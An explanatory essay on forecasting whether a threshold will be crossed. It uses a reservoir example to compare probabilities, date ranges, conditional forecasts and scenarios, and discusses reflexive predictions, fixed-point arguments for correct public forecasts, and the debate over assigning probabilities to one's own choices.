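# Forecasting thresholds with date ranges and structural conditions instead of probabilities

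## What are the ways to forecast that a threshold will be crossed?

A threshold forecast is a prediction of whether, when or under what conditions a quantity will pass a given level, such as 1.5 °C of global warming, the point at which a bank becomes insolvent, or a particular ability in an AI system. Many forecasters give a probability that the crossing will happen by a certain date. Others give a range of dates and the conditions the crossing depends on, but no probability. Their main reason for leaving it out is that people act on forecasts, so publishing a probability may change the behaviour being predicted. The forecast may then turn out wrong, or turn out right only because it was published.

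Whether that is a good reason depends partly on what each kind of forecast commits the forecaster to. The differences are easiest to see by comparing several wordings of a forecast about the same threshold.

### One reservoir, four forecasts

Suppose a reservoir that supplies a city and the farms around it is at 45% of capacity. Below 20%, the intake pipes start to draw mud and the water board has to ration water. A hydrologist could forecast the crossing in any of these forms.

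| Form | The hydrologist's statement |
|---|---|
| Event probability | There is a 30% chance that the reservoir falls below 20% of capacity by the end of 2028. |
| Horizon range | The reservoir will fall below 20% some time between June 2028 and October 2030. |
| Conditional forecast | If the board leaves withdrawals as they are, the chance of falling below 20% by the end of 2028 is 60%. If it cuts them by a fifth, the chance is 5%. |
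| Scenario | Two dry winters come in a row, the board puts off rationing until after an election, farmers pump harder, and the level passes 20% in August 2028. |

A single outcome can't refute an event probability. If the reservoir runs low, the hydrologist can fairly reply that events with a 30% chance often happen. Her forecasts have to be judged together. Of a hundred unrelated events to which she gives a 30% chance, about thirty should happen. If sixty do, her forecasts are poorly calibrated. Statisticians score such sets of forecasts with proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for reporting what she believes, provided that her report doesn't affect the outcome.

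As worded here, the range is a strict forecast. The hydrologist has said that the crossing will happen between the two dates, so she would be wrong if it happened in March 2028 or if the reservoir were still at 25% in November 2030. Forecasters seldom mean anything so strict. They may mean that the crossing has an 80% chance of falling between the two dates, but that is a probability and takes as many cases to test as any other. Or they may mean only that the dates look plausible, and then it is hard to say what would count against the forecast.

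With the conditional forecast, only the branch that happens gets a test. If the board cuts withdrawals by a fifth, nobody ever learns whether the 60% was sound, and if it cuts them by a tenth, neither number gets a trial. This form is no rival to probability, since the example contains two of them. The missing piece is a probability for the board's own decision. Write *c* for the chance that the board makes the cut, and suppose that it will either do that or do nothing. The overall chance of a crossing is then

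0.60 × (1 − *c*) + 0.05 × *c*

which comes to 30% if *c* is about 0.55, and to 49% if *c* is 0.2. A hydrologist who stops at the two conditional numbers has said that the answer lies somewhere between 5% and 60% and has left the reader to judge the board.

The scenario commits the forecaster to the least. She claims only that the chain of events is coherent and deserves some planning. A critic could refute the scenario by showing that it is impossible, perhaps because two winters as dry as any on record would still leave the reservoir at 30%. A wet 2028 would not refute the scenario. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, because every added event also has to happen.

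### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The level of the reservoir depends on rain and on how much water people take out, and people may change how much they take after reading a forecast. Roger Buck, a philosopher of science, gave a standard example of this difficulty in 1963, and *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) starts from it. An agricultural economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers hear the forecast, believe it and put their land to other uses. The economist may have judged the market correctly before she published, but so many growers switch that the oversupply never comes, and the price may even rise a little.

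The sociologist Robert Merton had already described the reverse case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is a sound and fairly liquid bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue for their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy starts out false and becomes true through the behaviour it provokes. He mentioned the opposite only in a footnote, calling it the suicidal prophecy, though most people now call it self-defeating. Buck's wheat forecast is an example. Merton contrasted both kinds with predictions in astronomy, where forecasting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also noted that the error is hard to catch because whoever spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof that they were right all along.

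Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks a bank run into steps. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws. That withdrawal gives a second depositor grounds for the same belief, the two withdrawals persuade a third, and eventually the withdrawals make the bank fail. Biggs tests whether a prophecy is self-fulfilling by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief were different and everything else stayed the same. This lets him relax Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the start, which is awkward when there was no settled fact to make the belief true or false. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake their belief for a mere response to the facts. This last condition seems too narrow for forecasting, because farmers who expect water rationing may fill their tanks early and lower the reservoir even when they know they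 are hastening the rationing.

Both stories are invented, so neither shows how often this happens. Biggs says real cases are hard to identify, since banks also fail because they are insolvent, and the queue outside looks much the same. Economic historians ask whether a bank's earlier finances and outside economic shocks would have predicted its failure, and they suspect a self-fulfilling panic only where those fail to explain it.

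The direction of the effect is not always obvious in advance either. Publishing the hydrologist's 30% might lead households to save water, which would raise the level, and farmers to hoard it, which would lower the level. To judge which effect is larger, she would need to know how much water farmers can store and how much households can save on their gardens.

### What makes a prediction reflexive

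Buck called such forecasts reflexive predictions, and philosophers argued about the term until the mid-1970s. He set four conditions, which Harel lays out:

- The prediction would have differed in truth or falsity if its status, public or private, had been different.
- That status was necessary for people to hold the beliefs that moved them.
- People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
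- Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

The last of these matters because a prediction can help bring about its own outcome in an ordinary way, as when a railway timetable comes true partly because the railway publishes it. Adolf Grünbaum, another philosopher of science, accepted the appeal to normal conditions in his *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”* (1963). He and Buck still disagreed about whether reflexive predictions occur only in human affairs, and Buck described their exchange as a polite exercise in talking past each other.

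George Romanos proposed a simpler definition in 1973, under which a prediction is reflexive if the way someone formulates or disseminates it is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Mary Vetterling accepted this definition in 1976 but kept only dissemination. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, thinks Romanos's version is too strict, because Romanos had in mind publication that is sufficient to bring the event about, and chance nearly always plays a part in social life.

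Kopec's counterexample is an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine among decided voters, and ten more voters will each toss a coin to choose. Jones wins only if all ten coins favor him, a chance of about one in a thousand. An analyst then predicts a Jones victory on television. Because of the broadcast, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, and his chance of winning rises above 99.9%. But the broadcast is not enough to guarantee his victory, because he would still lose if all ten coins favored Smith, so on the strict reading the prediction is not reflexive. Kopec therefore reserves "strongly reflexive" for predictions whose publication is enough to change them from false to true or from true to false, and calls a prediction "weakly reflexive" if publication changes the probability of the event.

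Harel objects that these definitions, including Kopec's, are too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many papers will appear in open journals in his field and publishes the prediction in one of those journals. If the count would otherwise have fallen one short, his own paper makes the prediction true, even though no one has reacted to it. Harel wants to count only cases in which agents change their behaviour because they believe the prediction.

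Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, argues that Kopec's measure understates some self-fulfilling effects. His example comes from experiments that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported in 1981. A strong form of economic theory predicted that people would contribute nothing to a shared good. Most groups contributed between 40% and 60% of what they had, but economics graduate students gave only about 20%. Researchers still dispute whether training in economics makes people less generous or less generous people choose economics. If the training makes them less generous, the theory has moved behaviour much closer to its own prediction, but the effect is very weak by Kopec's measure because the chance that everybody contributes exactly nothing has barely changed.

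Lowe's point matters less for thresholds than for predictions of a quantity, because the event probability concerns only whether the threshold is crossed. A reservoir at 19% has crossed it, and so has one at 12%. Kopec's weak sense therefore fits best, with Harel's requirement added: a reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes the chance of what it forecasts by changing what people believe. Statisticians call such forecasts performative. Under this definition, switching from a probability to a range can help only if it changes what readers believe and therefore what they do.

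### The belief and the published number

All of this concerns published forecasts. Buck's conditions compare a public prediction with the same prediction kept private, and Kopec distinguishes an event's probability if someone disseminates the prediction from its probability if nobody does. The hydrologist can make the same distinction. She may think the chance of a crossing is 30% if she keeps her figure private and 12% if she publishes it, because the board would then act. She can consistently hold both beliefs, but she still has to choose a figure for the front page. If she prints 30%, it will be wrong once people read it, and 12% may reassure the board into doing nothing.

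For the argument about reflexivity, a forecast is private only while the people whose behaviour it concerns don't know about it. A confidential memo to the head of the water board is unpublished, but it reaches the person best placed to change the outcome. A forecast can also be communicated without being stated. Kopec points out that a school that puts a new pupil in the group for poor readers has made a prediction to anyone who knows what the group is for. A board that quietly orders water tankers has done something similar.

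### Four objections to publishing a probability

People who say that reflexivity rules out probabilities may be making any of four quite different claims.

The boldest claim is that no correct public probability exists. The forecaster revises her number to allow for her readers' reaction, they react to the revised number, and this repeats without end. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani had published a theorem on correct public prediction in 1954, and their *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) recalls that this regress first led people to think such prediction might be impossible. They wrote the paper to correct Buck, who had argued that the forecaster catches up with her readers if the revisions converge, and who they thought had misunderstood the theorem. Under stated assumptions, mathematics can settle whether some number, called a fixed point, stays true after publication.

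A more modest objection is that a correct number exists but nobody can obtain it or check it. Experts who know that their answers will influence the board may slant them. Publishing a forecast also makes the outcome harder to interpret as evidence, as Kopec shows with an election of three voters. An analyst has a theory that voter A will back candidate X, so she predicts that X will win. When she keeps the prediction to herself and the other two voters decide by coin flip, X is three times as likely to win if her theory is true as if it is false. When she announces the prediction and it persuades voter B to back X, the factor drops to two. Kopec's other versions of the example give factors of four and three quarters, and in the last case X's victory is evidence against the theory that predicted it. Cejka (2022), in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, responds to Kopec by treating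 the problem as a bias, which is less serious because analysts can sometimes estimate a bias and correct for it.

Some theorists think people cannot assign probabilities to their own choices. On this view, a water board can estimate how likely a dry winter is, but not how likely it is to impose rationing while it is still deciding whether to. The forum post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* quotes the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, whose account of rational choice includes no subjective probability for an act, and the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, who prefers models in which people have no beliefs about a choice while they are making it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, disagrees. It traces the idea that prediction and decision belong to separate standpoints back to Kant, and argues that this idea now causes more confusion than it clears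 up. If Spohn and Gilboa are right, the board cannot give a value for *c* in the reservoir formula, though an outsider watching the board might be able to.

The last claim is that even a correct probability would be harmful or useless. A regulator who knew that a bank had a 40% chance of failing would hesitate to announce it. A board that knows there is a 30% chance of crossing a threshold still doesn't know whether to repair pipes or ration water to farms.

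These claims are separate arguments. Anyone who fears that publishing the correct probability would start a bank run assumes that one exists, and so does anyone who objects only that it is hard to elicit. Answering one claim may also leave the others unanswered. For example, a proof that a stable public probability exists would not settle whether the regulator should publish it.

Forecasters also withhold probabilities under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of its inputs. Hydrologists might disagree about whether ten dry years reflect a new climate or ordinary variation, and one group's model might give 10% where another's gives 70%. This problem differs from reflexivity because it remains even when nobody reads the forecast. If the hydrologist sealed her forecast until 2031, publication could not affect the outcome before then, but experts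 would still disagree about rainfall. If she also runs the water board, doubts about choosing and predicting at the same time may remain too. Better rainfall records could narrow the gap between 10% and 70%, but she could not use them to predict how farmers would respond to a published forecast.

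## Can a probability stay correct once it has been published?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". His 1928 book on economic forecasting, *Wirtschaftsprognose*, mainly criticized the Harvard Economic Service, which predicted business conditions from charts known as the ABC curves. Walter Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, describes this objection and a second one, that an economy is too complex to show the regular patterns the Harvard forecasters were looking for. The objection about reactions would have applied even if the curves had been perfect.

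Morgenstern illustrated this with Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should stay on to Dover. Morgenstern saw no end to this guessing and called it an insoluble paradox. He thought the problem could only be worse in an economy, which has far more than two people in it.

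The story makes forecasting look harder than it is because it allows only two forecasts, that Holmes will go to Dover or that he will get off early, and he does the opposite of whichever one a newspaper publishes. A forecaster could publish a probability instead. Suppose that Holmes and Moriarty each pick a station at random, with chances set so that neither can do better by changing his own. Publishing those chances then gives neither man a reason to change them. Morgenstern himself ended up close to this answer. He and the mathematician John von Neumann returned to the chase in their 1944 book on game theory, which relies on random choices of this kind.

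Farmers and voters don't toss coins to outwit forecasters, so this doesn't settle whether a published forecast about them can stay correct. But it suggests looking for a number that would still be correct after people reacted to its publication, instead of endlessly tracing each guess and the response to it.

### The replies of 1954

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) looked for a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. They assumed that the forecaster could already make a correct private prediction, to isolate the effect of publication. In their commodity market, the price depends on suppliers' expectations, which depend on the published forecast. They proved that a correct public forecast exists if the price has a lowest and a highest possible value and the reaction to the forecast is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast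 never causes a sudden jump in the result. They believed that social life normally meets both conditions.

Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, applied the same reasoning to elections that year. Voters who read a poll may move towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote after a poll showing a tie, but her vote falls by 0.2 points for each point above 50% that a poll gives her. If a pollster publishes 52%, she will get 51.6%. If he publishes 51.7%, she will get 51.7%, to the nearest tenth. With a bandwagon effect of the same size, he would need to publish 52.5%. In either case, the pollster can publish a correct forecast by accounting for its effect on voters.

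### Solving for the number

The same method works for the probability of a single event. Let *p* be the published probability and *g*(*p*) the chance of the event once people have read it. The published probability is correct if *g*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *g*. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a correct forecast in this way for outcomes of any kind. The chance of the event after a forecast of zero, *g*(0), need not equal its chance if no forecast is published, because telling people that there is no risk may well change what they do.

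If *g* is continuous, a fixed point must exist. To prove this, take the gap between the chance that results and the number published:

*h*(*p*) = *g*(*p*) − *p*

At *p* = 0 the gap *h*(*p*) is *g*(0), which is at least 0 because no chance is negative. At *p* = 1 it is *g*(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because no chance exceeds 1. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1, by the intermediate value theorem. The published probability is correct wherever *h*(*p*) = 0.

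For an event with several possible outcomes, such as an election with three candidates, the forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then replaces the intermediate value theorem, which no longer suffices. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for any continuous function that maps such lists to such lists. Grunberg and Modigliani used it, as did Simon.

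The reservoir gives a simple case. In a severe drought, suppose the chance that it falls below 20% of capacity is

*g*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

so that every ten points on the published probability persuade people to save enough water to take five points off the chance. Setting *g*(*p*) equal to *p* gives 1.5*p* = 0.9, so the correct number is 0.6. The hydrologist can honestly publish 0.6 even if she privately put the chance at 0.9.

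Suppose she doesn't solve the equation and publishes 0.9. People save water, and the chance drops to 0.45. She publishes 0.45, people relax, and the chance rises to 0.675. If she publishes that, the chance falls to 0.5625, and publishing 0.5625 raises it to about 0.619. Each error is half the size of the previous one and on the other side of 0.6, so her revisions approach the correct number.

This convergence depends on how strongly people react. Suppose instead that *g*(*p*) = 1.5 − 2*p* in the middle of the scale, and that the chance always stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The fixed point is 0.5. A forecaster who starts slightly too high, at 0.55, would move to 0.4, then 0.7, then 0.1, and would end up alternating between 0.95 and 0.05 indefinitely. Grunberg and Modigliani's objection to Buck rests on cases like this, in which a correct number exists but a forecaster never reaches it by revising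 her forecast to match each new result. If she knows *g*, she can calculate the correct number before publishing anything. She could also move only a quarter of the way towards each new result, which would take her from 0.55 to about 0.513 and then 0.503.

### A trigger that leaves no correct number

Now suppose the water board rations water if the published probability is above 0.5 and otherwise does nothing. The chance of falling below 20% is 0.1 with rationing and 0.9 without it.

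No published probability is correct in this case. If the hydrologist publishes 0.5 or less, the board does nothing and the chance is 0.9. If she publishes more than 0.5, the board acts and the chance is 0.1. Her most accurate option is exactly 0.5, which is still 40 percentage points too low. This is true even if she knows the board's rule and the effect of rationing perfectly.

Boeken and colleagues give a starker example, in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large wave of Covid-19 infections is above one half. The wave is certain to come unless they impose distancing, which is certain to prevent it. Boeken and colleagues too find that no single probability is correct, but they show that a forecast can be correct if it gives a separate probability for each decision the policymakers might make.

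The hydrologist's problem comes from the sudden drop in *g* at 0.5. A forecast is correct where the graph of *g* meets the diagonal, the line on which the chance equals the published number. The graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so an unbroken curve would have to meet it somewhere. The board's rule instead makes *g* jump from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

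The size of the drop also limits how far off the best forecast has to be. When the curve drops across the diagonal, either the top or the bottom of the drop is within half its height of the diagonal, so the best forecast misses by at most that much. The board's rule produces a drop of 0.8, which is why the hydrologist misses by 0.4. If rationing had cut the chance only from 0.55 to 0.45, there would still be no exactly correct number, but publishing 0.5 would miss by only 0.05. An upward jump doesn't rule out a correct forecast, because the curve has to get from above the diagonal to below it, and an upward jump can't take it there.

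### Several correct numbers

Publishing a high probability can also make a shortage more likely. Suppose that farmers who see a probability above 0.5 fear rationing and fill their tanks, which raises the chance of a shortage to 0.9. At 0.5 or below, they leave the water where it is, and the chance is 0.1. This reaction jumps as sharply as the board's rule, but the hydrologist can correctly publish either 0.1 or 0.9, because farmers respond to each number in a way that produces that probability.

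The mathematics of fixed points doesn't determine which number she should publish, and neither does accuracy, because each number would hold up equally well over many such droughts. In choosing a number, she is choosing how likely a shortage will be. She should probably choose 0.1, but her reason would be that shortages are bad. Merton's bank works the same way. Historians of computing sometimes say that Moore's law, the prediction of steadily denser chips, came true partly because chipmakers planned around it.

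Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes two types of people behind these two patterns. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be jammed. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors who join a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, Palacio-Vera finds that a correct public prediction may be possible even where a correct private one is not. Before the forecaster speaks, the outcome depends on expectations that nobody can observe. Her announcement sets those expectations, so her main difficulty is getting people to believe her.

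Harel concludes that self-fulfilling reactions pose no special problem for prediction, because they only help the forecaster to be right. That seems correct if the aim is accuracy, but it leaves out the forecaster's influence on the outcome. This influence is greatest in these cases and is easy to miss afterwards because the forecast looks accurate.

### Do real reactions jump?

The proof that a fixed point exists assumes continuity, and critics of the 1954 papers attacked that assumption. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued in 1982 that Simon had treated votes as continuous when they come in whole numbers. Harel illustrates the objection with a mayoral election with ten voters, where a candidate can get 60% or 70% but never 62.4%. Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could show what is possible in politics, and he thought the proof unnecessary because published election forecasts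 do sometimes come true.

Also in 1982, the philosophers Øfsti and Østerberg published a second attack, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*. They argued, among other things, that people see and remember rounded numbers. A pollster may calculate 42.8752%, but readers take it as 43%, so their reaction can change only when the rounded figure changes.

Simon replied to Aubert that year and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In his book *Impossibility*, the cosmologist John Barrow criticized Simon on the grounds that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices. Barrow wanted to explain how Simon could claim to prove possible what Karl Popper and Donald MacKay claimed to have proved impossible. Steven Durlauf wrote in a review of the book that this criticism missed the point, and Barrow repeated it in reply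 in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*.

The critics are right that the proof fails because votes come in whole numbers. In the town of ten, suppose six people vote for the mayor if the poll gives her five votes or fewer, and five do if it gives her six or more. A poll that gives her five will be wrong, and so will a poll that gives her six, but each will be off by only one vote. The failure of the exact theorem matters only as much as the size of the jump in votes. In a town of a million, a jump of one vote would be only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

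Event probabilities avoid part of Aubert's objection, because the mayor's chance of winning can take any value from 0 to 1, even with ten voters. Newspapers still round probabilities, but rounding does little harm when people's reactions change gradually with the published number. Suppose the correct public probability of a drought is 60.4%, people react as strongly as in the first reservoir example, and the newspaper prints 60%. The actual chance of a drought then becomes 60.6%. Distinguishing 60% from 60.6% by counting outcomes would take more than 25,000 comparable drought forecasts.

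Large jumps are a more serious problem, and the sociologist Richard Henshel had good reason to expect some. Shops charge $39.99 because many customers who would pay that refuse to pay $40. Henshel concluded that the theorem might be logically faultless and still describe nothing real. People may treat probabilities the same way, ignoring a 49% risk but preparing for one of 51%. Officials might also write a number into a rule, as the water board did. Harel takes such cases to show that continuity fails for many central predictions in social science. Harel adds that a correct forecast may still exist in each case, but someone has to check.

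Economists' own models don't guarantee continuity either. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to an economy of traders facing uncertainty. He found that even when the economy is otherwise well-behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct public prediction exists in concept in most self-defeating cases. No one has counted real cases, so "most" is a judgement about how people usually react.

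### When nobody knows exactly where the trigger is

The board's rule had a trigger at exactly 0.5. Real officials seldom commit themselves so precisely, and even if they do, the forecaster may not know the number. Suppose that as far as anyone can tell, the trigger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If the hydrologist publishes 0.45, there is a one in four chance that the board acts, and the overall chance of a shortage is 0.7. If she publishes 0.55, there is a three in four chance that it acts, and the overall chance is 0.3. At 0.5 the board is as likely to act as not:

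0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

So 0.5 is now correct. Uncertainty has turned the sudden drop into a steep slope, and a slope has to cross the diagonal.

Whether this solves the problem depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the board's decision is random, perhaps because it depends on which members turn up to vote, the chance of a shortage is 0.5. But the members might know that they act on forecasts above 0.47, and only the hydrologist might be unsure. Her 0.5 is then a fair summary of what she knows, while an insider would put the chance at 0.1. Across many water boards with different triggers, shortages would follow half of her forecasts of 0.5, so those forecasts would be well calibrated. Yet the chance at each board would be either 0.1 or 0.9. Her 0.5 is an average of the two, and a farmer deciding what to plant would much prefer to know which one applies to him.

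When the slope is steep, a small error in locating the trigger can also make the forecast badly wrong. If the trigger actually lay between 0.5 and 0.7, the correct probability to publish would be 0.58. If a hydrologist still published 0.5, there would be no rationing and a 90% chance of a shortage.

### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani argued that anyone able to predict privately could also work out how people would react to a published prediction, because private prediction already requires knowing how people form their expectations and act on them. This does not seem to follow. A forecaster may know from long experience how farmers behave in a dry spring but have no idea what they would do on reading that a shortage is 60% likely, because no newspaper has ever printed such a forecast.

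Palacio-Vera makes a similar complaint. To calculate the correct number in Grunberg and Modigliani's market, a forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers will believe her. In the first reservoir example, 0.6 was correct if readers fully believed the forecast. If readers discount her forecasts so that each one has half the effect, the response function becomes 0.9 − 0.25*p* and the correct number is 0.72. If she publishes 0.6, the actual chance will be 0.75.

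In 1964 the Austrian economist Kurt Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's market model over successive seasons. In his version farmers plant in one season and sell in the next, as in the standard "cobweb" model of farm prices. Palacio-Vera reports that with perfect public forecasts the price swung by smaller and smaller amounts until it settled, provided that the market was stable to begin with, but that with imperfect forecasts it never reached equilibrium.

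In Palacio-Vera's own model, people also learn from their mistakes. If enough of them are hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her. This result helps much more with traffic reports, since commuters face the same road every morning and can adjust, than with a threshold that a reservoir may cross once in a generation.

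Mistakes about the reaction do more harm when people follow the forecast than when they resist it. Take a reaction that pushes towards the forecast:

*g*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

The correct number is 0.5. If the hydrologist thinks the first term is 0.13, she will solve the equation and publish 0.65. The chance of a shortage then becomes 0.62. Her forecast is off by only three points, which no one is likely to notice, but her mistake has made a shortage 12 points more likely. In the drought example, where people resist the forecast, the same mistake would lead her to publish 0.62 instead of 0.6 and lower the chance of a shortage by one point.

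Harel describes a harder obstacle, taken from the economist Bruno Frey, which is that people sometimes react to a prediction by inventing something. For example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the announcement and invents a technology that makes the asteroid miss. Harel concludes that when reactions are creative, the response function cannot be defined and correct prediction is always impossible.

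Harel's argument works against a statement that the asteroid will hit. It works less well against a probability, which can include some chance that an engineer thinks of something. The physicist might publish 90% on the grounds that people have found ways out of one desperate situation in ten. Nobody has good records of desperate situations involving asteroids, so the 90% would be close to a guess. The correct probability is therefore very hard to find, but that doesn't show that none exists. Harel also says that creativity makes behaviour hard to predict even when no forecast has provoked it.

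### How strongly do people react?

Most published evidence on reactions to forecasts comes from elections. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which voters were told that a party was gaining or losing in the polls. News of a gain made them more likely to vote for the party (a bandwagon effect), and there was some evidence that news of a loss made them less likely to. The researchers found no underdog effect, in which voters move toward a party that is losing. The pattern was the same for large and small parties. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, report that other studies disagree about how strong the two effects are. They link the bandwagon effect to quick, shallow thinking and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness, so both may occur in the same electorate and partly cancel out.

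Those studies concern vote shares, whereas *Projecting Confidence* (2020), by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, examines published chances of winning. The researchers showed people forecasts of an invented race and also ran a game in which voting cost the players money. Forecasts stated as probabilities made people more certain who would win, confused many of them and reduced voting. The game measured behaviour, which most survey experiments don't, but its players were shown a forecast and paid a small fee to vote. Real voters may never see the forecast, and many vote from habit or duty. The experiments give good evidence that some people react to a published probability, but much weaker evidence of how many votes it shifts in a national election.

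Even a small shift in votes can noticeably change the probability of crossing a threshold when the expected result is close to it. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to win by two points, with a standard error of four points. Her chance of winning is about 69%. If publishing that figure keeps enough of her supporters at home to cut the expected lead to one point, her chance falls to about 60%. If her expected lead had been 15 points, losing one point would have made almost no difference to her chance of winning.

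Prediction markets continuously publish probabilities as prices. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point*, a preprint from a researcher at a private firm, that a market price can work as a focal point, something people coordinate on because each expects the others to notice it. Donors and journalists learn from the price how likely a candidate is to win, and also what other donors and journalists are probably reading. Nechepurenko expects them to react to the price much more than ordinary voters do.

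Nechepurenko's main political example is the debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in June 2024. On the betting platform Polymarket, the chance that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate to about 50% by the next day. Biden withdrew in July. Donors had surely heard about the odds, but they had also watched the debate, and Nechepurenko accepts that the available evidence can't show whether the market hastened the decision.

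Nechepurenko also proposes an index to predict which price movements will influence people, based on whether a movement lasts, whether traders agree about it and whether many of them take part. Trump's price jumped by about 11 cents on the dollar after the debate, and by about the same amount after the attempt to assassinate him in July. Four hours later, only two cents of the first jump remained, while the second had held in full. The index is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the shooting. These figures are rough, because Nechepurenko had no direct measure of how concentrated the trading was and assumed it was moderate both times. More importantly, the index doesn't measure what anyone did after seeing the price, so it can't confirm that the shooting influenced donors more than the debate did.

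The paper's strongest case is finance. After a high inflation figure in April 2024, the market-implied chance that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in June fell from roughly 50% to 19.4% in a day. Traders certainly use such numbers, but this fall shows news changing a probability. Showing reflexivity would require evidence that the probability affected what the Federal Reserve did.

Nechepurenko writes that the size of the effect "remains an open empirical question", since to measure it researchers would need events that moved the price without changing anything else. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of the Brexit referendum in 2016, and Leave won. Overconfident Remain supporters may have stayed at home, or the markets' estimate may have been wrong.

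Polls and prediction markets also make *g* harder to estimate because readers see several numbers at once. Nechepurenko cites research showing that, for long periods, the main platforms gave different probabilities for the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who adds one more number has less influence than the reservoir examples assume, and so less to correct for.

### What is left of the impossibility claim

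Morgenstern's claim was too general. If people's reaction changes gradually with the published probability, at least one probability stays correct after publication, however strong the reaction is and even if repeated revisions would not lead to it. If publishing a higher probability makes the event more likely, a correct probability exists even when the reaction is sudden, and there may be several. The claim holds when publishing a high enough probability suddenly makes the event less likely, the drop is large enough to matter, and people know which probability triggers it. Rules that require officials to act at a stated probability come closest to meeting these conditions, and their writers could avoid the problem by making the response increase gradually with the forecast.

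Much more often, the difficulty is practical. A forecaster who has never seen people react to her number has to guess how they will, and the evidence from elections and markets is of little help. This is a good reason to distrust a published probability when many people will act on it and the outcome is close, but a much weaker reason to think that no correct probability exists.

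## Can an outcome that people are still deciding have a probability?

An overall forecast for the reservoir needs a value for *c*, the chance that the water board cuts withdrawals. Some philosophers think that a person who is still deciding should not assign a probability to her own choice, a thesis they call "deliberation crowds out prediction." The thesis would apply even to a forecast that nobody else read, so finding a fixed point does not answer it.

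### Betting on your own decision

Suppose for simplicity that the chair of the board decides alone. She counts a shortage as a loss of 100 and the cut itself as a loss of 30. If she leaves withdrawals as they are, the chance of a shortage is 60%, so her expected loss is 60. If she cuts them, the chance is 5%, so her expected loss is 30 + 5 = 35. Cutting is better by 25, and the calculation doesn't use *c*. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that probabilities for one's own options are useless in this way. To choose, a person needs to know what would follow from each option, but not how likely she is to choose it.

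Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, agrees with Spohn and adds an argument about betting. His weak thesis is that someone who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. This is easy to accept, since there is little point in weighing an option you are certain you won't take. His strong thesis is that she should assign no probability to any of her options.

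To get from one to the other, suppose a bookmaker offers the chair a bet that pays 1 if she cuts withdrawals and nothing if she doesn't. The price is 0.9. She can combine either decision with either answer to the bookmaker, which gives her four options with these expected losses:

| | Accept the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Cut withdrawals | 34.9 | 35 |
| Leave them alone | 60.9 | 60 |

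Her best option is to accept the bet and cut. The same is true at 0.99 or any price below 1, because she can make sure she wins. Her fair price is therefore 1, the full payout. If a fair price measures a probability, she must put the probability of cutting at 1. Levi takes this to mean absolute certainty, since even a tiny discount would be unwarranted. She then no longer regards leaving withdrawals alone as a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it is no longer one of her options.

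In any decision, the same argument would remove every option worse than the best one before the person had chosen. Principles of rational choice would then have nothing to rule out, making them what Levi calls "vacuously applicable". He avoids this result by denying that the person choosing should have a probability for her own choice.

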